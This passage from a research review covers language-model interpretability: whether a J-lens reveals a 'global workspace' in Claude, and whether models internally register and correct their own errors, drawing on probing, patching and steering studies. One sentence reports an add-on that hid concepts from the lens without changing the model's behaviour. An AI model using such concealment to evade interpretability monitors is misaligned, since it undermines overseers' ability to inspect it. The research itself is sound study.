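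None of the factors depends on how much activations vary along v, so a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance. The J-space's small share is therefore not by itself evidence of a special compartment for thought. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, had already proposed another explanation, that the readings amount to predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. Ostrow and colleagues object that this explanation's mathematics assumes normally distributed activations, which transformers don't have.

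The theory also raises a doubt about the split between automatic and flexible processing. Anthropic found that features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and other bookkeeping. A lens that favours slowly changing directions would tend to miss such features, whatever their role in reasoning. But this can't explain why the same Spanish-to-French swap changed some answers and not others, or why the character count appeared in the readings only when a question required it. The comparisons between tasks on the same text are therefore good evidence for the split, while the list of features the lens left out is weaker evidence.

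Mackey and colleagues built an add-on that hid concepts from the lens without changing a model's behaviour on ordinary text. This is another reason to trust swaps more than readings, and to give the least weight to a concept's absence from the list.

### How far the workspace comparison goes

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark and accept much of the comparison. They think the J-space makes information globally available, one of the two properties they require of a conscious machine, but they see only preliminary signs of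 the other, self-monitoring. They originally objected that 25 active concepts is far more than human working memory holds, and that there was no evidence of the sudden, all-or-none entry of information seen in brains. Further tests partly answered both objections. With lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readings at a time, and when the researchers blended the vectors for two countries, the activations settled on one of them from about 38% of the way up the layers. Dehaene and Naccache still urge caution about parallels with the human mind, because the J-space has no dedicated neurons and Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and no activity of its own between inputs.

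In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that some representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning, but inconclusive evidence that these form one connected system. Separate mechanisms might make different representations available, and the J-lens would group them together because they all affect what the model says. The evidence also doesn't show that a transformer contains the separate processors that a workspace is supposed to connect. They remain highly uncertain whether Claude has subjective experience.

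The brain's workspace also relies on signals that circulate in loops, whereas an ordinary transformer passes each activation up through its layers once. Wang and Reid examined two small models that loop through the same layers several times before producing a token. Both had something like a J-space. One model rebuilt the J-space's contents on every pass, so an edit lasted only if the researchers repeated it in all the remaining passes. The other carried the contents through all sixteen passes, but edits worked only within a window of about two passes.

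## Does a model register whether its own answer is right?

A model can work out that the animal that spins webs has eight legs, without writing out the steps, and still not check whether "8" is correct. Sceptics doubt that models can make this check, because a model that favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia can't catch the mistake by consulting the same probabilities again.

### First-order and second-order confidence

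Neuroscientists who study human decisions distinguish two possible sources of confidence, and Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the distinction to language models. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also supplies the confidence in it. For a language model this is the answer's log-probability, usually averaged over its n tokens:

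average log-probability = (1/n) Σ log p(token | text so far)

An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an average log-probability of about −0.51. A second-order system evaluates the answer separately once it is complete, and this evaluation can indicate that the answer is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

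They argue that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always has the most confidence in the answer it chose. This is slightly too strong, since such a system could catch some errors by flagging every low-probability answer as doubtful. But it couldn't reject an answer to which it had given a high probability, or switch to a different one. The test of a second-order signal is therefore whether it contains information that the token probabilities don't.

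### Calibration and the first truth probes

Early research mostly tested whether models' confidence was calibrated. For example, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

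Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. A model that gets 75% of questions right and always states a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

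Other researchers looked for the information in activations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that distinguished true statements from false ones with 60–80% accuracy. The classifiers did better than methods based on output probabilities, which also depend on sentence length and word frequency. Hadas Orgad and colleagues then probed models' own answers in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). According to Kumaran and colleagues, Orgad's team found the most information at the exact answer tokens and identified cases in which a model encoded the right answer but consistently wrote a wrong one.

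### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Some of a model's errors begin before it has an answer to evaluate, when it answers a question it should have declined. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one that determines whether the model answers or declines. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a circuit leads the model to decline by default. When a question concerns something the model knows, a group of features becomes active and inhibits that circuit, which allows the model to answer.

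The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Recognition switches off the default refusal, and the model writes something plausible instead. VentureBeat suggests this could explain why models give false information about famous people but refuse questions about obscure ones. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a test with an invented name, Michael Batkin. Claude normally declined to say which sport he played, but when the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it said he played chess.

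*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in the Gemma 2 models. Some features for unknown names worked across several types of entity. As a check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

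These features reflect more than knowledge. Further work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that telling Haiku to play a child made its "I don't know" features more active, even on a question it could normally answer. And to tell which of two answers about a subject is right, a model has to evaluate the answer itself, not just recognise the subject.

### Confidence stored at a line break

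Two Google DeepMind studies looked for such an evaluation. In the earlier one, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when a model states how confident it is. They gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They then showed it each question again with its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

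Attention only carries information forward, so the activation at the line break can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request that follows. If that activation contains the model's confidence, the model must have computed that confidence before anyone asked for it.

Steering gave the first evidence that it does. The researchers computed directions for high and low confidence and added them to the model's activations at different positions. Adding them at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the request, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Adding them had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the position just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token.

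A line break could also carry information about the answer's content, so the researchers swapped activations between questions. They took the line-break activation from a question the model answered with low confidence and inserted it into one answered with high confidence. The model then stated lower confidence, although its question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused only the general disruption expected from inserting an activation from another question.

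The researchers also blocked attention between particular positions. In a short version of the prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than a control, but blocking its attention to the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. The model evidently retrieves a stored assessment, at least in part, rather than working one out when it receives the request. In the full prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the information also passed through some of the hundred or more tokens between them.

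Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question and doesn't rely only on the answer's token probabilities.

However, Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the variation in confidence that token probabilities don't explain must therefore be bias or noise.

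The main results also held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, swapping activations at the line break still changed the stated confidence, but replacing the activation there with an average did not. Its written reasoning also contained information about confidence, so the line break was no longer the only source.

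### How Gemma judged its own answers

The second study tested whether the same signal helps a model detect its errors. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence, without giving any reasoning. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". Finally, they asked it to give the correct answer.

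Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. When checking its answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones, so about 84% of its rejections would be correct. But about 18% of the answers it confirmed would still be wrong, compared with 24.5% before checking.

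The log-probabilities of the wrong answers did not help predict which ones the model rejected (AUROC 0.48). The model's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a linear probe on the line-break activation at layer 30 was the best (0.96). Other analyses in the paper put these at 0.53, 0.70 and 0.89, respectively. The probe relied on more than wording, because a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers did little better than chance.

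The researchers compared the probe's predictions with the best they could make from the model's behaviour, using its stated confidence, its token probabilities and, where relevant, whether the answer was right.

| What they predicted | AUROC from behaviour | AUROC from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model confirms an answer | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Whether it confirms a wrong answer | 0.72 | 0.96 |
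| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

When asked for a second answer, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The software always picked the most likely token, so the gain didn't come from random sampling. But the second answers often included written reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, and this may explain part of the gain.

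To test whether the line break contributes to the judgment, the researchers used activation patching on 1,000 questions. They measured error detection with d′, a score from psychology that compares how often the model confirms right answers with how often it confirms wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means the model doesn't distinguish the two. Replacing the activations at the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at only the line break, at layer 30, then raised d′ to 0.89. Restoring the activation at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

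Replacing the line-break activation with an average while leaving the answer intact had no effect. The model could apparently use the last answer token instead, because averaging both positions did more damage in the middle layers than averaging that token alone. So although the line-break activation is enough to restore much of the model's error detection, it isn't necessary.

Patching also copies everything in an activation, which may include the answer itself. Patching the line break could therefore have helped because later layers recovered the answer from it and computed a new verdict. The earlier study's swaps make this less likely, since they transferred confidence between unrelated questions, but Kumaran and colleagues don't report an equivalent swap for these verdicts.

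Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. It confirmed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and restoring the line break again recovered most of the lost error detection. The researchers also asked Gemma whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed the cases in which Gemma had answered "neither", and found it much worse at judging its own answers there, confirming only 55% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones. The probe still predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence.

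### A verdict is not the truth

The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the model would say "Y" or "N", so an AUROC of 0.99 means that it predicts the model's verdict very well. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of that verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues write that the activation contains more information about the model's accuracy than the model's stated confidence does. Their results show more directly that the activation contains more information about the verdict than about accuracy, and the model judges most of its wrong answers to be right.

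The verdict reflects information about whether the answer is right that log-probability does not capture. Log-probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding whether the answer was right raised this to 0.77. Two answers with the same average log-probability therefore tend to get different verdicts if one is right and the other wrong, as a second-order signal requires.

The signal is much weaker at predicting which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe scored 0.61, so it would rank a successful correction above a failed one about three times in five. The behavioural score was 0.48, no better than guessing. Qwen's results were similar, with 0.68 for the probe and 0.58 for the behavioural score. The probe did better on the sentence-comparison task (0.86), but a model that changes a wrong label there has only two others to choose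 from.

The signal might also measure how unfamiliar a question is, since models get unfamiliar questions wrong more often. To check, Kumaran and colleagues randomly sampled 20 answers from Gemma to each question and used the share that were right as a measure of its knowledge. The direction of a probe for this knowledge was almost exactly perpendicular to that of the verdict probe. This doesn't establish that the two are independent, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together, as people's heights and weights do. Even after the researchers accounted for this knowledge, the verdict probe improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change, which is stronger evidence.

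The best evidence comes from an experiment that tested Gemma on wrong answers written by another model. Each of 1,929 questions had a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong one on the same topic and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma confirmed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. The questions were the same each time, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the differences. Gemma must have been assessing how well each answer fitted its question.

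The model still confirmed 59% of its own wrong answers to those questions. A model's own mistakes are also the wrong answers it rates most plausible, so this result may not reflect a bias toward its own work.

### Errors about familiar subjects

Mistakes about famous people and places are a harder test, because a model can have strong associations with a subject and still get a fact wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association helps a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but could also lead it to say he was born in Chicago.

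The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and sorted the errors by how much the model had relied on the prompt's subject. For each prompt, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. In LLaMA, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

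They then trained probes to separate each group of errors from right answers. The best probe on LLaMA scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 and 0.49. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or false. When they trained LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors.

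Unassociated errors were more common overall, so average scores can overstate how well error detection works on the subjects people ask about most. On the most popular subjects, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors, which are hard to detect, therefore made up about three in ten errors on these subjects, compared with about one in a hundred on the least popular subjects.

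This is compatible with the Google DeepMind results, because Cheang and colleagues took activations from the prompt, before the model had written an answer, whereas Gemma's signal appears once the answer is complete. Evaluating the completed answer might catch some associated errors, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't separate these from Gemma's other mistakes. Even before the answer, the activations carry some information, since the 0.69 is well above the 0.49 for probability.

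*HACK* (2025) distinguishes errors models make because they lack a fact from errors they make despite having it. Probes for the second kind of error still worked when the style of prompt changed. Self-checking also seems to depend on knowledge. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of false statements in areas where they gave more correct answers.

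### Correctness probes on new subjects

If a model had one general signal for "this is right", a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Results are mixed and depend on which subjects researchers compare.

A probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on the sentence-comparison task also predicted its verdicts on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.59 on the sentence task. Probes trained to predict which errors Gemma could fix didn't transfer usefully in either direction.

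Probes for correctness often fail on new material. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other datasets. Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, a dataset of invented answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, which shows that the dataset contained a readable signal, but along a different direction. Training on several datasets together improved transfer considerably. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes transferred only when their directions were similar, and most weren't.

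*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction from fifty questions by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers. This direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for log-probability. A direction computed from science questions also worked on some related exam subjects, but not on TruthfulQA. These figures may be provisional, because the paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

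Failures on simple statements suggest that some truth probes may be detecting something other than truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published a well-known set of truth probes in 2023, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with classifiers that see only the wording. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller transferred well to statements about Spanish translations, with 97% accuracy compared with 49% for the wording-only classifiers. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements were 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55% accurate in one with 70 billion. At 7%, the probe was nearly always backwards, as it would be if it had learned to detect that the first number was bigger.

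*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same reversal with negation. Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified simple statements almost perfectly, but systematically classified true statements containing "not" as false, and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. Perhaps the early layers encode that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and only later layers incorporate the "not".

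A model may well use separate signals for different types of question, so when a detector transfers poorly between types, that doesn't show the model has no signal. But it means a detector tested on trivia may fail on medical or legal questions.

### Traces of self-monitoring after post-training

The J-lens offers a less direct view of self-monitoring. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers searched the lens's readings for words that express a reaction to the model's own behaviour, and compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model.

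When the system prompt told Sonnet to play a character such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before its reply. They didn't rank highly when the prompt identified it as Claude, and they never did in the base model. The transcripts didn't contain the word "disclaimer".

In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readings. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret them as the model registering its own failure, but acknowledge that they may be a response to the instruction instead.

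The clearest case involves preferences. The researchers first asked Sonnet to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the capitalized word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings. It was much weaker in the base model, or when the reply began with Sonnet's preferred option or a factual error.

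"BUT" therefore seems to mark a conflict with what the model would normally choose, rather than a mistake about the world. Factual errors produced words such as "false" and "although" in both models, so post-training isn't needed for every reaction of this kind. The researchers read these words but didn't test whether removing them would change the model's behaviour.

The reaction had little visible effect on what Sonnet wrote. In 88% of cases Sonnet went on to argue for the option it had originally rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. When the opening contained a factual error or gave someone else an obviously wrong preference, Sonnet argued for it only 3% of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

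## Do models act on that signal and correct themselves?

A model can detect a conflict and continue anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did when researchers wrote the start of its reply for it. To correct a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and fix it. People can fail at any of these. For example, someone checking a restaurant bill may sense that the total is too high without seeing which item is wrong, or find the item without knowing the right price.

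### The 2023 finding

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their own solution and answer again. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's mathematics score barely changed, but its score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have made the model more likely to choose one of them.

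In another version of the experiment, the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. GPT-3.5's mathematics score then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it fixed about a third of its mistakes. Some of these fixes may have been luck, because the software drew tokens at random on each attempt. But the model's main problem was noticing which answers were wrong. Without the key, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

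Taking a majority vote among separate responses can also be more accurate than having models review each other's work. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's solutions scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

### Correcting a user's mistake but not its own

Later work showed that a model may fail to correct an error it is able to fix. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, if a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explains that it is 2. If Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measures the difference as

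blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 36.3% of the time in the first case and 55.6% in the second, its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, and turning reasoning mode on instead raised it to 84%.

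Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. In common instruction-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematics too, although most of the examples were not about mathematics.

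Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Steering the activations towards the side for user errors made two small models correct more errors, while steering with random vectors mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

However, every test item contained an error, so whoever added "Wait" already knew there was something to correct. The results also look weaker on mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

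### Weaker models, shallower errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured separately how often models notice their errors and how often they fix them, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The table shows what share of its wrong solutions each model called wrong, and what share it corrected under three conditions.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Called wrong | Corrected on request | Corrected with its own guess at the faulty step | Corrected within three rounds |
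|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

DeepSeek-Chat, by far the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors when asked. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. Redoing a calculation will often fix a slip, but a model that has misread a question is likely to misread it again.

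The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek corrected five of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate (6% to 35%) includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and all three models are now old.

Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem afresh can remove an error that the model never noticed. Noticing an error didn't guarantee a correction either, as GPT-3.5's figures show. But Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

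### What a surface check misses

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, detect errors in simple sums. A typical solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers changed one of the two 13s to another number, such as 16, and asked the model whether the solution was valid. They then traced which parts of each model affected its verdict.

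All four models relied heavily on "consistency heads", the researchers' name for attention heads that respond strongly when the digits of the result match those of the final answer. These heads can detect that 13 and 16 differ, but they don't check whether either number is the sum of 5 and 8.

A check like this misses errors that the solution repeats. When the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of cases correctly, compared with about 60% when only one of the numbers was wrong. A case counted as correct only if the model also accepted the correct version of the solution. Yet the models made no mistakes when they had to complete the sums themselves.

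The models failed to use this ability because they check the sum before the correct one is available. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, while the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers. As in the Othello model, lower layers can't access what higher layers computed at earlier tokens. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B into layer 1 at the following token, the model's accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%.

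*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports a similar result in Gemma 2 2B. On a set of three-digit additions chosen so that half the model's outputs were wrong, probes on the upper layers still read the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. The researchers suspect that the probes were refining partial information rather than reading a finished answer. They then used probes to flag doubtful steps in word problems and had the model redo those steps. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong, so most errors remained even with the probes' help in finding them.

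### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "Wait" on their own, then abandon an approach and try another, which is called backtracking. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models without reasoning training also correct planted errors partway through an answer, so the training doesn't create the ability from nothing.

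In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in the base model's activations. They ran the same reasoning texts through the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model built from it. For each model, they averaged the activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, then subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction).

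Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often, but adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The direction doesn't directly raise the score of the word "wait". The base model evidently represents something, perhaps doubt, that the reasoning model has learned to respond to by backtracking. But the direction was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

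That reasoning model had learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, rather than directly through reinforcement learning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted sentences from reasoning models into a few categories by function and found a steering vector in the base model for each category. The base model then wrote the solutions, and whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, that model's activations determined which vector to add.

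For four models trained by reinforcement learning, these hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, they closed about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, and that distillation adds new ones. The hybrids still need the reasoning model to identify when to steer, which may be the hardest part.

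*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces in more detail how a model checks its own answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning to solve number puzzles, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model tries one combination after another and writes "not 28" or "this works" after each. When an attempt succeeds, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attend strongly to the target number in the prompt. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. The researchers found similar components in the base model, before reinforcement learning.

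Like the consistency heads, these heads compare numbers in the text, so by themselves they wouldn't catch a miscalculation that happened to give 28. But the model has already written out the result of each attempt, so its lower layers can use that result. This may be one reason written reasoning helps with checking, since it avoids the problem of the model computing a sum too late to use it in the check.

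More backtracking isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested models on a spatial puzzle that let them undo their moves. Weaker models backtracked heavily and gained from it. Stronger models rarely backtracked, and the two strongest scored lower when undoing was allowed.

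Models can backtrack without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of activations instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one option and then changed to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions. The option it abandoned was usually the wrong answer whose wording most resembled the question.

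### Signals that models leave unused

Kumaran and colleagues found a signal in Gemma that predicts the model's verdicts on its own answers. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to use such a signal to trigger backtracking, but other results only partly support this hypothesis.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether reasoning models' intermediate answers were correct. The probes scored an AUROC above 0.7 on every dataset, and above 0.9 for one model on hard competition problems. They performed much worse on a comparable model without reasoning training. But the reasoning models often kept working after they had reached the right answer. Stopping them once the probe rated an answer as very likely correct cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy, so the models were making poor use of the signal.

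Models also carry on when the signal indicates an error. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-3B separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. After only the first step, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words. Yet the model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for right ones (4.87).

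Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, and none helped much. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate errors but can't correct them. The details suggest a narrower explanation. Much of the signal may reflect how hard a problem is, which doesn't help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem. When the probe chose among twelve solutions, the model scored 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The patching test, which mixed in activations from a correct solution, often left the model incoherent, so it reveals little about how the model normally uses the signal. The researchers also didn't test whether further training could teach a model to use it.

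When asked to revise only its wrong solutions, the model corrected about one in 40, which raised its score from 60% to 61%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in four open models, which solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. The paper still argues that the main bottleneck is noticing errors, because expressions of uncertainty inserted into the reasoning did steer the models away from wrong paths.

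### Planting errors in the reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They did this 21,238 times. By their corrected count, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, explicitly repaired the error in 27% and carried it forward to a wrong answer in 28%.

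The line between bypassing and repairing is unreliable. A language model did the sorting, and changing its instructions moved the share of bypassed errors among the right answers from 4% to 89%. Human readers thought that it had counted too many repairs. The share carried forward is more solid, and it depended strongly on how hard the task was:

| Errors carried forward | GSM8K | Exam questions | Harder reasoning tasks |
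|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model | 5% | 3% | 17% |

The 41% figure is probably too high, because human readers reclassified some of those cases as bypassed. In difficult multi-step arithmetic, where answers are easy to score, Gemma still carried forward 65% of altered numbers. Errors early in the reasoning did more damage than those near the end.

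If a model bypasses an error in its written steps, the error doesn't affect its answer, but the model hasn't corrected itself in any strong sense. On easy problems, it may have computed the answer in its activations and relied little on the written steps.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that some of these silent recoveries do involve noticing the error. They planted arithmetic errors at the start of the reasoning on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family finished their reasoning with the wrong result and then gave the right final answer. This still happened when the researchers hid the original question, so the models can't always have been re-solving the problem.

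The researchers subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in runs where the model had recovered. The resulting direction promotes words such as "Wait" and "however" in one model and "wrongly" in another. Adding it to the activations made the models better at detecting errors. Jia and Mu had much less success with steering. At its strongest, it changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where Gemma had carried the error forward.

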